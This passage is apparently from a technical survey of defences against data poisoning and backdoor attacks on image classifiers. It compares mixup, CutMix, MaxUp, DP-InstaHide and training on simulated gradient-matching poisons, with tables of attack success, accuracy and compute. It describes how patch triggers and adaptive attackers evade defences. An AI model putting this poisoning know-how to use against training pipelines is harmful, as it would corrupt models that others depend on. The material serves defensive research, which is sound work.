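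Mixup also makes it harder for a model to learn isolated exceptions. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. An ordinary model learned nearly all the false labels and had a final test error of 16.6%. A model trained with strong mixup (α = 8) failed to learn 86% of them, and its final test error was 6.4%. A targeted poison also depends on the model learning an exception for one image, but random false labels are much easier to defend against than optimised poisons.

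CutMix can cut up or cover a backdoor patch, and it also separates the patch from its label. Suppose every training picture of a bird carries a patch. In a mixup image that is 30% bird, the patch appears at 30% strength and the label is 30% bird, so the patch still predicts the label perfectly. With CutMix, a small rectangle containing the whole patch may land on a picture of a car, and the label is then mostly "car". Other bird pictures lose the patch but keep most of their "bird" label. Because the patch no longer predicts the label reliably, the model has to learn what birds look like.

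All of these augmentations are a weak form of training on simulated poisons, in which the defender distorts the data at random rather than optimising the distortion.

### Backdoor patches in labelled data

In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2020 backdoor experiment with more runs. They put random 4×4 patches on CIFAR-10 images from one class, the target, and trained a ResNet-18 for 80 epochs. They then put the patch on test images from another class and counted how often the model assigned them to the target class. The table gives averages over 20 runs with different pairs of classes. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are filters that use the model's internal representations to look for poisoned examples and remove them.

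| Defence | Success, 10% of the class patched (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Success, whole class patched (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 94.3 | 98.3 | 85.0 |
| Mixup | 23.9 | 94.4 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| CutMix | 7.0 | 95.1 | 14.1 | 94.2 |
| Spectral signatures | 48.3 | 92.3 | – | – |
| Activation clustering | 44.0 | 89.4 | – | – |

Mixup had no effect when the whole class carried the patch, as expected from the argument about labels. Clean accuracy is also consistent with that argument. The undefended model lost 9.3 points, and the target class makes up 10% of the test set, so the model apparently failed on almost every target-class picture without a patch. CutMix restored nearly all of that accuracy. Filters can't help here because the class has no clean pictures to compare the poisoned ones with.

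The 2020 experiment used only four runs and was less favourable to CutMix, with a success rate of 36% when the whole class carried the patch and 23% when a tenth of it did. The 20-run figures deserve more weight, but the large gap suggests the outcome varies a lot with the classes and the patch.

CutMix also did well against two subtler backdoors, again over 20 trials. It cut the success rate of a hidden-trigger attack, in which the training images don't visibly contain the trigger, from 60% to 10%, and that of a clean-label attack from 65% to 15%. Mixup cut these rates to 20% and 25%.

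Augmentation works less well on a model that already has a backdoor. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tested whether mixup and cutout could erase two kinds of backdoor, each with a 100% success rate. Mixup reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch to 68%, and cutout reduced it to 28%. For a "Trojan" trigger, the rates fell less, to 96% and 50%. The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when the distorted images resemble the trigger.

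### Backdoor patches in unlabelled data

In self-supervised learning, a model learns general visual features from unlabelled pictures, and a developer then trains a small classifier on those features with a few labelled examples. The pictures often come from the web with little checking. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) tested i-CutMix, a version of CutMix that needs no labels, on about 127,000 ImageNet pictures in 100 classes. The attacker pasted a 50×50 patch, about 5% of the image area, onto half or all of the pictures in one class.

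They compared it with their own filter, PatchSearch, which looks for small regions with an unusually strong influence on the model. The table gives attack success in percent, averaged over ten target classes. MoCo and BYOL are self-supervised training methods.

| Model and training method | Share of class patched | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | Half | 34.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
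| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | All | 51.2 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v2 | Half | 14.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-18, BYOL | Half | 42.0 | 7.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

i-CutMix removed between 82% and 86% of the attack's success in every setting. It also raised clean accuracy by about five points with MoCo and half a point with BYOL. PatchSearch removed more, but the developer has to train one model on the poisoned data, search it and then train another, which roughly doubles the computation.

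Tejankar and colleagues also took i-CutMix apart to see which component mattered, using one target class and the ViT-B model.

| What the developer pastes into each image | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5 | 28.5 |
| Piece of another image, mixed target (i-CutMix) | 75.6 | 5.4 |
| Piece of another image, unmixed target | 71.4 | 2.1 |
| Black box | 71.5 | 26.9 |
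| Random noise | 70.5 | 29.9 |

These results are evidence against the idea that cutting works by covering the trigger, because a black box covers the trigger as well as a piece of another picture does but barely reduced the attack's success. Tejankar and colleagues think that pasted pieces of real pictures force the model to consider the whole image, because a small region is no longer enough to determine the answer. The evidence is weak because it covers only one target class, but it gives developers a reason to prefer CutMix to cutout against patches.

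Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) later had much less success with PatchSearch in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*. With half the class patched, only 5.4% of the pictures PatchSearch removed were poisoned, and it threw away about a tenth of the dataset. In their test on one target class, i-CutMix gave higher accuracy than PatchSearch with a low attack success rate, and adding i-CutMix to either filter improved the result.

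None of these experiments includes an attacker who designed the trigger to withstand CutMix. Qian and colleagues mention an attack that hides its trigger in the image's frequencies so that it survives augmentation. Such a trigger has no single location, so pasting a rectangle over part of the image may not remove it.

Some newer defences combine mixing with other techniques. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) deals with semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training images have labels. Blurring the images and changing the loss reduced attack success from 90% to 1% but lowered clean accuracy. The method then adds mixup, both to recover that accuracy and to spread any remaining trigger over all the classes. According to the paper, mixup leaves the trigger pattern intact and only weakens its link with the target class.

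### Targeted poisons before and after the attacker adapts

The hardest test in both papers by Borgnia and colleagues is gradient matching, the targeted attack from *Witches' Brew*. The attacker perturbed 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255, and the defender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 40 epochs.

The adaptive attacker crafts the poisons on a clean model trained with the defender's augmentation. The table gives the 2020 results. The compute column is based on the counts above and accounts for MaxUp's late start. The last two rows show a form of differentially private training at two noise levels.

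| Defence | Success, ordinary attack (%) | Success, adaptive attack (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Compute relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90 | 90 | 92.08 | 1.0 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81 | 91.64 | 1.0 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.62 | 1.0 |
| Two-way mixup | 45 | 72 | 91.50 | 1.0 |
| Four-way mixup | 5 | 55 | 87.45 | 1.0 |
| MaxUp, four cutouts | 5 | 20 | 86.05 | 2.2 |
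| Gradient noise, 0.01 | 77 | 86 | 91.33 | about 1.0 |
| Gradient noise, 0.05 | 1 | 40 | 81.62 | about 1.0 |

Four-way mixup cuts the attack's success rate from 90% to 5% with almost no extra computation if the attacker doesn't expect it, but the rate goes back up to 55% once the attacker adapts. Adapting is easy because the attacker only has to train a model with the same recipe, which adds as little compute for the attacker as for the defender. The random draws also offer little protection, because the attacker can find perturbations that work on a model trained on such mixes without predicting which images will be mixed together.

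MaxUp was the most effective defence, at 20%, plausibly because the copy it chooses depends on the model's current weights, which the attacker can't know in advance. It is also the only augmentation in the table that needs noticeably more computation.

Against CutMix, the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that the attacker can't know where the rectangle will fall, which would explain why adapting the attack didn't help much, but not why it made the attack weaker. With about 20 runs each, the difference between 75% and 60% could be due to chance.

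The small number of runs limits the other comparisons too. One success in 20 is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 25%, four in 20 with 6% to 44%, and 11 in 20 with 32% to 77%. Adapting the attack therefore clearly weakened four-way mixup, but MaxUp's lead over four-way mixup under the adaptive attack is only borderline. Some of the averages also can't come from exactly 20 runs. For example, 81.25% fits 13 successes in 16.

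The 2020 paper's title, which describes protection "without an accuracy tradeoff", is accurate for two-way mixup, CutMix and cutout. These lose about half a point of clean accuracy, but the adaptive attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time against all three. Four-way mixup lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy and MaxUp lost 6.0. Longer training might recover some of that accuracy, since heavily augmented data take longer to learn, but neither paper includes a test of this.

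The adaptive figures may also be too favourable to the defender, because the attacker changed only the model used for crafting. A more thorough attacker could also mix or cut the poisoned images while optimising them, and keep only perturbations that work on average. Geiping and colleagues adapted their attack on CutMix in the same limited way, by crafting on a clean model trained with CutMix.

On ImageNet, two-way mixup cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 50%, and four-way mixup cut it to 30%, over ten trials. Borgnia and colleagues report no adaptive attack on ImageNet.

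Older targeted attacks work when a developer keeps a pretrained network fixed and retrains only the last layer. Either mixup or CutMix reduced the success rate of Poison Frogs, which makes a poisoned image resemble the target in the network's internal features, from 80% to 5%. Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons, still succeeded 70% of the time against mixup and 50% against CutMix. For unlearnable data, results vary enough that *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) calls the response of poisons to augmentation unpredictable.

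### The DP-InstaHide theorem

An adaptive attack can't break a proof, so Borgnia and colleagues looked for a mathematical guarantee in differential privacy. A randomised procedure 𝓜 is differentially private if removing or changing one example barely alters the probability of any outcome. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes U,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in U] \le e^{\gamma}\, \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in U]$$

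Papers usually write ε for the privacy parameter γ, but ε already stands for the perturbation bound. A small γ means strong privacy.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a limit on poisoning. Let J be the attacker's expected cost, a non-negative measure of how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. The attacker tries to make J small. Each altered example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e<sup>γ</sup>, so after l alterations

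$$J(\text{poisoned}) \ge e^{-l\gamma}\, J(\text{clean})$$

The bound holds for any attack, including one by somebody who knows the whole dataset and the training procedure.

DP-InstaHide supplies the private procedure. Its name comes from InstaHide, an earlier scheme that combined mixup with random masks to hide training images and that other researchers soon broke. DP-InstaHide averages k images with equal weights and adds random noise η, drawn separately for each colour value from a Laplace distribution of scale σ:

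$$z = \frac{1}{k}\left(x_1 + \dots + x_k\right) + \eta$$

Suppose the original dataset has n images, the procedure produces T noisy mixtures, and no two possible images are more than 1 apart when the differences in all their values are added up. The theorem then gives

$$\gamma = T \max\{A, B\} \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

$$A = \log\left(1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{n}\, e^{1/(k\sigma)}\right), \qquad B = -\log\left(1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{n}\, e^{-1/(k\sigma)}\right)$$

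The proof compares the dataset with a copy that lacks one image, x<sub>0</sub>. A random group of k images contains x<sub>0</sub> with probability k/n. If the group doesn't contain x<sub>0</sub>, the two datasets give the same distribution of mixtures. If it does, replacing x<sub>0</sub> with another image moves the average by at most 1/k, because the images are at most 1 apart and each has weight 1/k. Moving the centre of Laplace noise by 1/k changes the probability density at any point by a factor of at most e<sup>1/(kσ)</sup>. Combining the two cases gives the expressions inside the logarithms, and the factor T accounts for releasing T mixtures.

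Mixing therefore helps because each image has less influence on a mixture, so the same noise hides it better, and because most mixtures don't contain that image. The values below are for CIFAR-10 with n = T = 50,000 and noise of scale 16/255.

| Images per mixture, k | Privacy parameter γ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 256,000 |
| 2 | 5,500 |
| 4 | 211 |
| 8 | 51 |
| 16 | 27 |

Four-way mixing lowers γ more than a thousandfold, to 211, but that is still far too large to be useful. With a single poisoned image, the theorem of Ma and colleagues guarantees only that the attacker's cost stays above e<sup>−211</sup> of its original value, or about 10<sup>−92</sup>. The attacks above used 500 poisoned images, and guaranteeing that this many can't cut the attacker's cost by more than half would require a γ of about 0.0014. More mixing can't achieve that, because γ never falls below T/(nσ), which is 16 at this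 noise level. Reaching 0.0014 would require noise with a scale of about 720, whereas the data span a total distance of 1.

These figures also rely on an assumption that CIFAR-10 doesn't meet. Each image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so two images can be up to 3,072 apart. Rescaling the images to satisfy the assumption shrinks the noise by the same factor, which raises γ from 211 to about 6 × 10<sup>8</sup> for k = 4. Drawing new mixtures in each of 40 passes, as normal training does, multiplies T, and therefore γ, by a further 40. The theorem places no meaningful limit on poisoning at realistic settings.

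The theorem also differs from practice in smaller ways. It requires equal weights. *NeuroMixGDP* (2022) explains that random weights can give one image nearly the whole mixture, which removes the benefit of averaging. The two papers by Borgnia and colleagues report matching results for gradient matching, but the 2020 paper describes random weights and the 2021 paper describes equal ones. A private release must also protect the labels. *NeuroMixGDP* adds separate noise to them, while the description of the DP-InstaHide experiments mentions noise only on the images.

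The theorem is more useful as a guide to which settings to try. In the 2021 experiments, more mixing and more noise made an adaptive attack less successful, consistent with the formula. Noise also helped augmentations that the theorem doesn't cover. For example, MaxUp with noise of scale 16/255 completely stopped adaptive gradient matching in those tests. Adding random noise takes almost no compute, but it can reduce clean accuracy. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) reports a drop of more than 4% from random noise alone, and largely avoids it by replacing part of that noise with noise optimised to leave the model's predictions unchanged. The optimisation requires gradients, so the added compute is no longer negligible.

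Mixup also works poorly with differentially private training, because an image that appears in two mixtures can influence two gradients, so the noise has to double. *DP-Mix* (2023) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at a privacy parameter of 8. Private training reached 72.5% accuracy without mixup, 49.7% with the doubled noise alone, and 50.1% with both the doubled noise and mixup.

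## Training on simulated poisons, timed against augmentation

Even with MaxUp, the most effective augmentation against an attacker who adapts, 20% of targeted attacks succeeded. Training on simulated poisons, which Geiping and colleagues proposed in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, is an alternative that takes more compute. They timed it against ordinary adversarial training, filters and CutMix in one code base with the same small network, which makes theirs the most direct comparison of adversarial training and augmentation. Training on simulated poisons worked against targeted poisons, but took about 16 times as long as ordinary training. It achieved almost nothing against backdoor patches and took 22 times as long, whereas CutMix, which pastes in pieces of other images, worked fairly well against them and took no extra time.

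### The algorithm

The defender doesn't know which image the attacker is after, so they simulate attacks on randomly chosen ones. Each minibatch goes through four steps:

1. Split the images at random into a poison part x<sub>p</sub>, which gets a share s of them, and a target part x<sub>t</sub>.
2. Choose a false label for the targets. Geiping and colleagues use the most common label in the poison part, because a real attacker usually takes the poisons from the class they want the target to join. With random false labels, the targets' gradients would largely cancel out.
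3. Run K steps of a poisoning attack on the poison part, to push the current model towards the false label on the targets.
4. Recombine the two parts and do one normal weight update, using every image's true label.

If the simulated attack is gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, step 3 searches for

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_p+\Delta, y_p),\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_{\text{false}})\Big)$$

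The cosine is highest when the two weight gradients point the same way. A real attacker takes about 250 steps and has to use a stand-in for the defender's model. The defender attacks the actual model in its current state, which makes each step more effective, and Geiping and colleagues use only five steps.

In ordinary adversarial training, the search raises the same loss that the update then lowers. Here the search optimises the attacker's objective while the update lowers the ordinary loss, so nothing like the inequality of Tao and colleagues applies, and only experiments support the defence.

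Plots of the models' internal features suggest how the defence works. In an undefended model, feature-collision poisons cluster around the target and cause the model to give it their label. A defended model instead assigns the poisons nearest the target to the target's class, despite their given labels, as if they were ordinary mislabelled pictures.

### What a gradient-matching step costs

A PGD step takes 2F, where F is the compute for one forward pass on the minibatch. A gradient-matching step takes more because the quantity it maximises is itself built from a gradient. By the same kind of layer-by-layer count:

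- Computing the poisons' weight gradient takes 3F, as in an ordinary update.
- Finding how that gradient changes with each pixel means differentiating back through both the backward and the forward pass. For each layer, this takes three matrix multiplications for the backward pass and one for the forward pass, or 4F.

The total is 7F, or 9F if the code also computes weight derivatives that it doesn't need. Only the poison part goes through these steps. The targets' gradient stays fixed during the search, so the defender computes it once. A whole update therefore takes

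$$C = 7KsF + 3(1-s)F + 3F$$

With K = 5 and s = 0.75, this is 30F, ten times ordinary training.

Another option is to simulate a feature-collision attack, which moves the poisons towards the target in the network's internal features. Each step needs only an ordinary input gradient, which takes 2F, and an update takes 10.75F. Both counts can be checked against published timings. Geiping and colleagues used an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and the A40 row comes from a rerun in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022).

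| Training | Simulated attack | Card | Ordinary time | Defended time | Measured multiple | Counted multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Gradient matching | 2080 Ti | 15:48 min | 4:13:51 h | 16.1 | 10.0 |
| From scratch | Gradient matching | A40 | 15 min | 2:26 h | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | Gradient matching | 2080 Ti | 16:31 min | 4:20:03 h | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | Feature collision | 2080 Ti | 16:31 min | 59:58 min | 3.6 | 3.6 |

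The count fits feature collision almost exactly but underestimates gradient matching on the 2080 Ti. Ordinary training took about the same time on both cards, so the difference between them comes from the search. Differentiating through a gradient requires storing many more intermediate results and running many small operations that the count leaves out, which may have slowed the older card more. The close match on the A40 is partly luck, because with s = 0.25, training on that card took 7.5 times as long as ordinary training, whereas the count gives 4.7.

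Gradient matching is also harder to spread over several processors than PGD. Each step runs a forward pass, a backward pass and then a backward pass through both, which takes about as long as two forward-backward pairs. Five steps and an update therefore make a chain of 11 pairs, as many as in ten-step PGD. The schedule is the same as in the earlier example, so the minimum time with unlimited processors is again about 57 minutes.

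Unlike PGD, which treats each image separately, the search also handles all the poisons in a minibatch together, because the cosine depends on their combined gradient. Processors that share a minibatch would have to exchange weight gradients at every attack step, not just once per update.

### Targeted poisons, training from scratch

In the main experiment, gradient matching altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255, and the defender trained a ResNet-18. Training on simulated poisons with s = 0.75 cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 0% over 20 trials. Clean accuracy fell from 92.01% to 88.32%.

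Two later papers, both proposing faster alternatives, report reruns with smaller shares of simulated poisons. Yang and colleagues trained for 40 passes on 100 poisoned datasets with a bound of 8/255. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* reports training for 80 passes on 20 datasets with a bound of 16/255.

| Share s | Success, 40 passes (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Time (h) | Success, 80 passes (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Time (h) |
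|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25 | 92.5 | 0:15 | 75 | 93.5 | – |
| 0.25 | 4 | 91.5 | 1:53 | 15 | 93.3 | 2:39 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 90.7 | 2:02 | 10 | 92.8 | 3:41 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 88.0 | 2:26 | 0 | 91.3 | 4:30 |

The reruns support the original result and suggest that much of the accuracy loss came from short training. With s = 0.75, the model lost 4.5 points of accuracy after 40 passes but 2.2 after 80. A share of 0.25 was enough to remove most of the attack's success in both settings with very little loss of accuracy, but it saved less time than the smaller share would suggest.

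Yang and colleagues warn that results from 40 passes may not carry over to longer training, because undefended models become easier to poison. Attacks on those models succeeded 25% of the time after 40 passes and 45% after 200. Yang's team didn't train on simulated poisons for 200 passes, which would have taken about 12 hours at the same speed. On Tiny ImageNet, a share of 0.5 cut the success of another attack, Bullseye Polytope, from 40% to 0% over ten trials. Training took seven hours instead of one, and accuracy fell from 61.8% to 53.5%.

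Ordinary adversarial training did worse in both tests against gradient matching. In the 80-pass rerun, it took 2:37 hours and left the attack with 60% success, at 92.0% clean accuracy. In *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), seven-step PGD training cut success to 2% over 100 runs, but clean accuracy was only 66.5%. That is surprisingly low for the stated bound of 4. Other researchers have reached 87% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, so the training recipe may partly explain it.

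### Other attacks and attackers who adapt

A model trained against one simulated attack might resist only that attack. To test this, Geiping and colleagues defended against each attack twice, once by simulating the same attack and once by simulating gradient matching. "Last layer" means that the developer retrained only the final layer of a pretrained network.

| Real attack | Training | Undefended success (%) | Same attack simulated (%) | Gradient matching simulated (%) |
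|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers, fine-tuned | 80.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 55.6 | 24.8 | 3.3 |

Simulating gradient matching worked at least as well as simulating the attack actually used in every row but one. These attacks all make small, optimised changes to correctly labelled images, so the results are evidence of protection against that family of attacks, not against poisoning in general. The defence was weaker against Convex Polytope, reducing the attack's success rate from 90% to 40% in a separate set-up chosen to suit that attack.

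Most of these attackers also knew about the defence, and crafted their poisons on a model they had trained with the same algorithm and settings as the defender. The exception was MetaPoison, for which Geiping and colleagues downloaded ready-made poisons. They also tried running the defender's algorithm while optimising the real poisons, but this weakened the attack because the extra perturbations obscured the gradient the attacker needed.

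An adapted attacker succeeded in none of the 20 trials, which is better than the 20% success rate against MaxUp, but with only 20 trials the true rate could still be as high as about 17%. Running more trials would have taken a lot of compute. Each takes around eight hours on one card, about half for the attacker's copy of the defended model and half for the defender's, so 20 trials take about 160 hours.

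The defence also remained fairly effective when the attacker poisoned more of the data. Geiping and colleagues tested up to 10%, which on CIFAR-10 means every image of the poisoned class. The attack's success grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of poisons and stayed lower than against an undefended model. Filters fail when 10% of the data is poisoned, as they do when a whole class carries a patch.

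### Retraining only the last layer

When a developer retrains only the last layer, training on simulated poisons takes almost the same time as ordinary adversarial training. The table gives results against Bullseye Polytope, with 1% of the images poisoned and each perturbed by up to 16/255. The adversarial training used five attack steps.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Time (min) | Multiple |
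|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91.97 | 8:04 | 1.0 |
| Random noise | 90 | 90.45 | 8:33 | 1.1 |
| Spectral signatures (filter) | 0 | 92.09 | 9:10 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial training, bound 8/255 | 5 | 77.80 | 42:20 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training, bound 16/255 | 5 | 58.98 | 42:37 | 5.3 |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.25 | 90 | 91.24 | 30:44 | 3.8 |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.5 | 70 | 89.83 | 35:06 | 4.4 |
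| Simulated poisons, s = 0.75 | 10 | 88.64 | 39:53 | 4.9 |

Training on simulated poisons took roughly the same compute as adversarial training at 8/255 and kept 11 more points of clean accuracy. Their attack success rates, 10% and 5%, differ by one trial. Smaller shares of simulated poisons gave almost no protection here, unlike in training from scratch, probably because the defender can adjust only one layer.

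A filter did better than both defences. No attacks succeeded, accuracy didn't fall, and filtering added about a minute. But Bullseye Polytope gathers hundreds of poisons around one point in feature space, which makes them easy to find, and the researchers also configured the filter with the expected number of poisons. A real defender wouldn't know that number, and an attacker who knows the filter can design poisons to evade it.

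In the diffusion-denoising paper, adversarial training failed against the same attack, Bullseye Polytope, which still had a 96% success rate. One explanation in the paper is that the poisons are already adversarial examples, so perturbing them further adds little. A simpler one is that the defender's perturbation bound was 4 and the attacker's was 16, whereas Geiping and colleagues used defence bounds of 8 and 16.

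A developer who retrains often can do the compute-heavy training on simulated poisons once and reuse the network. Geiping and colleagues trained a base network this way, then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without the defence. The attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% when they used the defence throughout, and clean accuracy was the same.

### Faster rivals

Training on simulated poisons showed that a defence could stop gradient matching without ruining accuracy, but later methods have come close in far less time. Yang and colleagues' EPIC drops training images whose gradients resemble no others in their class. At its mildest setting, it took 22 minutes, compared with 2 hours 26 minutes for simulated poisons. The attack then succeeded 2.7% of the time, and the model's accuracy was 90.9%. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* adds optimised and random noise during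 training. Training this way for 80 passes took 37 minutes and gave 0% attack success at 91.5% accuracy, while simulated poisons took 4 hours 30 minutes to get about the same result.

These rival defences have been tested less thoroughly against adaptive attackers. Yang and colleagues discuss how an attacker might evade EPIC but leave the experiment to future work. The friendly-noise researchers ran an adaptive version of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack based on gradient matching, and the attack's success rate rose from 22% to 31%, a change within measurement error.

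More recent work mostly cleans the data before training. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) passes each image through a network that can rebuild it only from a limited set of learned patterns, which strips out fine perturbations. It reports 0% attack success for gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, with over 91% accuracy. Cleaning an image takes only one or a few forward passes. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares each training image with a small set that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 targeted poisons, discarded less than 2% of the data, and kept attack success to at most 5%. It needs a few confirmed poisons to start from, which a developer without evidence of an attack won't have.

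### Backdoor patches, where the search fails

Geiping and colleagues also tried their approach on backdoors. The attacker put a 4×4 patch in the corner of 5% of the training images, either a random noise pattern or a tiny Firefox logo. The defender didn't know the patch, so each version of the defence trained the model on different substitutes:

- **Noise patch:** random noise in a rectangle of random size and position.
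- **Optimised patch:** a patch whose contents the defender adjusts by five steps of gradient matching.
- **Image patch:** a 16×16 piece of another image in the minibatch, with the label mixed to match. This is CutMix.

| Defence | Success, noise trigger (%) | Success, logo trigger (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 79.7 | 91.8 | 16:47 min |
| Noise patch | 29.8 | 66.1 | 92.0 | 20:20 min |
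| Optimised patch | 62.7 | 79.9 | 91.8 | 6:08:03 h |
| Image patch (CutMix) | 25.8 | 25.6 | 91.4 | 16:45 min |

Clean accuracy and time are for the runs with the noise trigger. The runs with the logo were nearly the same.

Training with the optimised patch took 22 times as long as ordinary training and hardly affected either trigger. It takes even longer than training on simulated targeted poisons because the patch also appears on the targets, so the search has to differentiate through their gradients too. Counting that at 7F per step for the whole minibatch raises the total by about a quarter, from 30F to 38F. The measured time, as a multiple of ordinary training time, rose by about a third.

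Geiping and colleagues suggest that gradient matching may be the wrong objective for a patch, or that the search should also have optimised the patch's position and shape. The step size also seems a likely cause. Five signed steps of 0.01 can change a colour value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small fraction of the range available to a patch, so the search may have ended close to where it began.

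Gradient matching also suits the simulation of targeted attacks better than patch attacks. Targeted attackers really do choose perturbations this way, so simulating it prepares the model for their attacks. An attacker with a patch just picks one, and the patch that best aligns two gradients in the current model needn't resemble, say, a logo. Variety in the training patches seems to matter more than optimisation. Training on noise patches protected mainly against the noise trigger, whereas training on pieces of real pictures, which contain many kinds of edges, colours and textures, worked equally well against both triggers.

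About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded against CutMix, compared with 7% to 14% in the 20-run experiments of Borgnia and colleagues. The set-ups differ in the number of poisoned images and the choice of trigger. CutMix also does little against a backdoor without a visible patch in the training data. In the friendly-noise paper, strong augmentation cut Sleeper Agent's success only from 83% to 70%.

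### Are mixup and cutout special cases?

Geiping and colleagues argue that earlier augmentation defences are special cases of their algorithm in which the simulated attack in step 3 is very simple. The defence becomes mixup if the attack lays a faint copy of the target over each poison, and cutout if it stamps a plain grey patch on random images.

The claim holds for how the images look but only partly for the labels. In the watermarking case, the algorithm would train on

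$$\hat{x} = (1-\lambda)\,x_p + \lambda\, x_t \quad \text{with label } y_p$$

where λ is the opacity of the watermark. Mixup makes the same image but gives it the label (1 − λ)y<sub>p</sub> + λy<sub>t</sub>. The algorithm teaches the model to ignore the faint second picture, while mixup teaches it to report that picture in proportion. Mixup also goes far beyond a faint watermark, since the second image can make up as much as half of the mixture. CutMix needs the same correction to the labels, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge. Cutout fits best because it leaves the label alone.

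The labels may not matter much for the defence. When Tejankar and colleagues pasted pieces of images without mixing the training target, the attack was no more successful, though they tested only one class.

The larger difference is that these simulated attacks involve no optimisation. With K = 0 and without the target gradient, which only the search uses, the compute formula reduces to 3F, the same as ordinary training. The special-case argument explains why augmentation takes so little compute, but it gives no reason to expect augmentation to protect as well as a five-step search. Adaptive gradient matching succeeded 55% of the time against four-way mixup, but in none of 20 trials against training on simulated poisons.

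### Ordinary adversarial training against backdoors

Standard adversarial training can make networks more vulnerable to backdoors. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that this vulnerability increased as networks became more robust to adversarial examples. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) favoured a narrower interpretation, that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers more readily when the trigger is consistent with the image's label.

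That reading fits the toy example of Tao and colleagues, in which adversarial training makes a model rely on the strong feature. A patch that always appears with the same label is a very strong feature, and a search that can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can't remove it.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the defence's effectiveness depends on the bound and the kind of perturbation. They put a 3×3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the target class and correctly labelled. As the defender's bound rose to 12/255, the attack's success rate increased to 100%. At 16/255 the success rate fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

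Spatial adversarial training worked much better. Its search moves pixels to new positions instead of changing their values, which distorts the patch. It did little against "blended" triggers, which are faint pictures laid over the whole image, and about 80% of those attacks still succeeded. Pixel-bounded training stopped them. Gao and colleagues also compared each search with random perturbations of the same type, made strong enough to give about the same clean accuracy.

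| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | Ordinary | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| 3×3 patch | Spatial adversarial training | 84.2 | 3.0 |
| 3×3 patch | Random spatial distortion | 83.7 | 45.0 |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.5 | 98.5 |
| Blended picture | Adversarial training, bound 4/255 | 87.2 | 4.6 |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.9 | 56.9 |

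Here the search clearly beat random perturbation, the opposite of what happened with optimised patches. The results probably differ because the two searches perturb different things. Gao and colleagues distort the whole image, including any real trigger in it, and the gradient leads the search to whatever the model relies on most. The optimised patch adds a new trigger and leaves the real one intact.

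Defenders seldom know the type of trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined the two searches. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76% to 56%. CutMix reduced accuracy much less, keeping it near 91% in Geiping and colleagues' test, but stopped fewer attacks. No one has compared the two defences on the same backdoors.

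Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on pixel-bounded training, using gradient matching with repeated adversarial retraining of the attacker's model. It succeeded less than 3% of the time, compared with up to 49% without the defence. They suspect the optimisation was too hard, so a better attacker might succeed more often.

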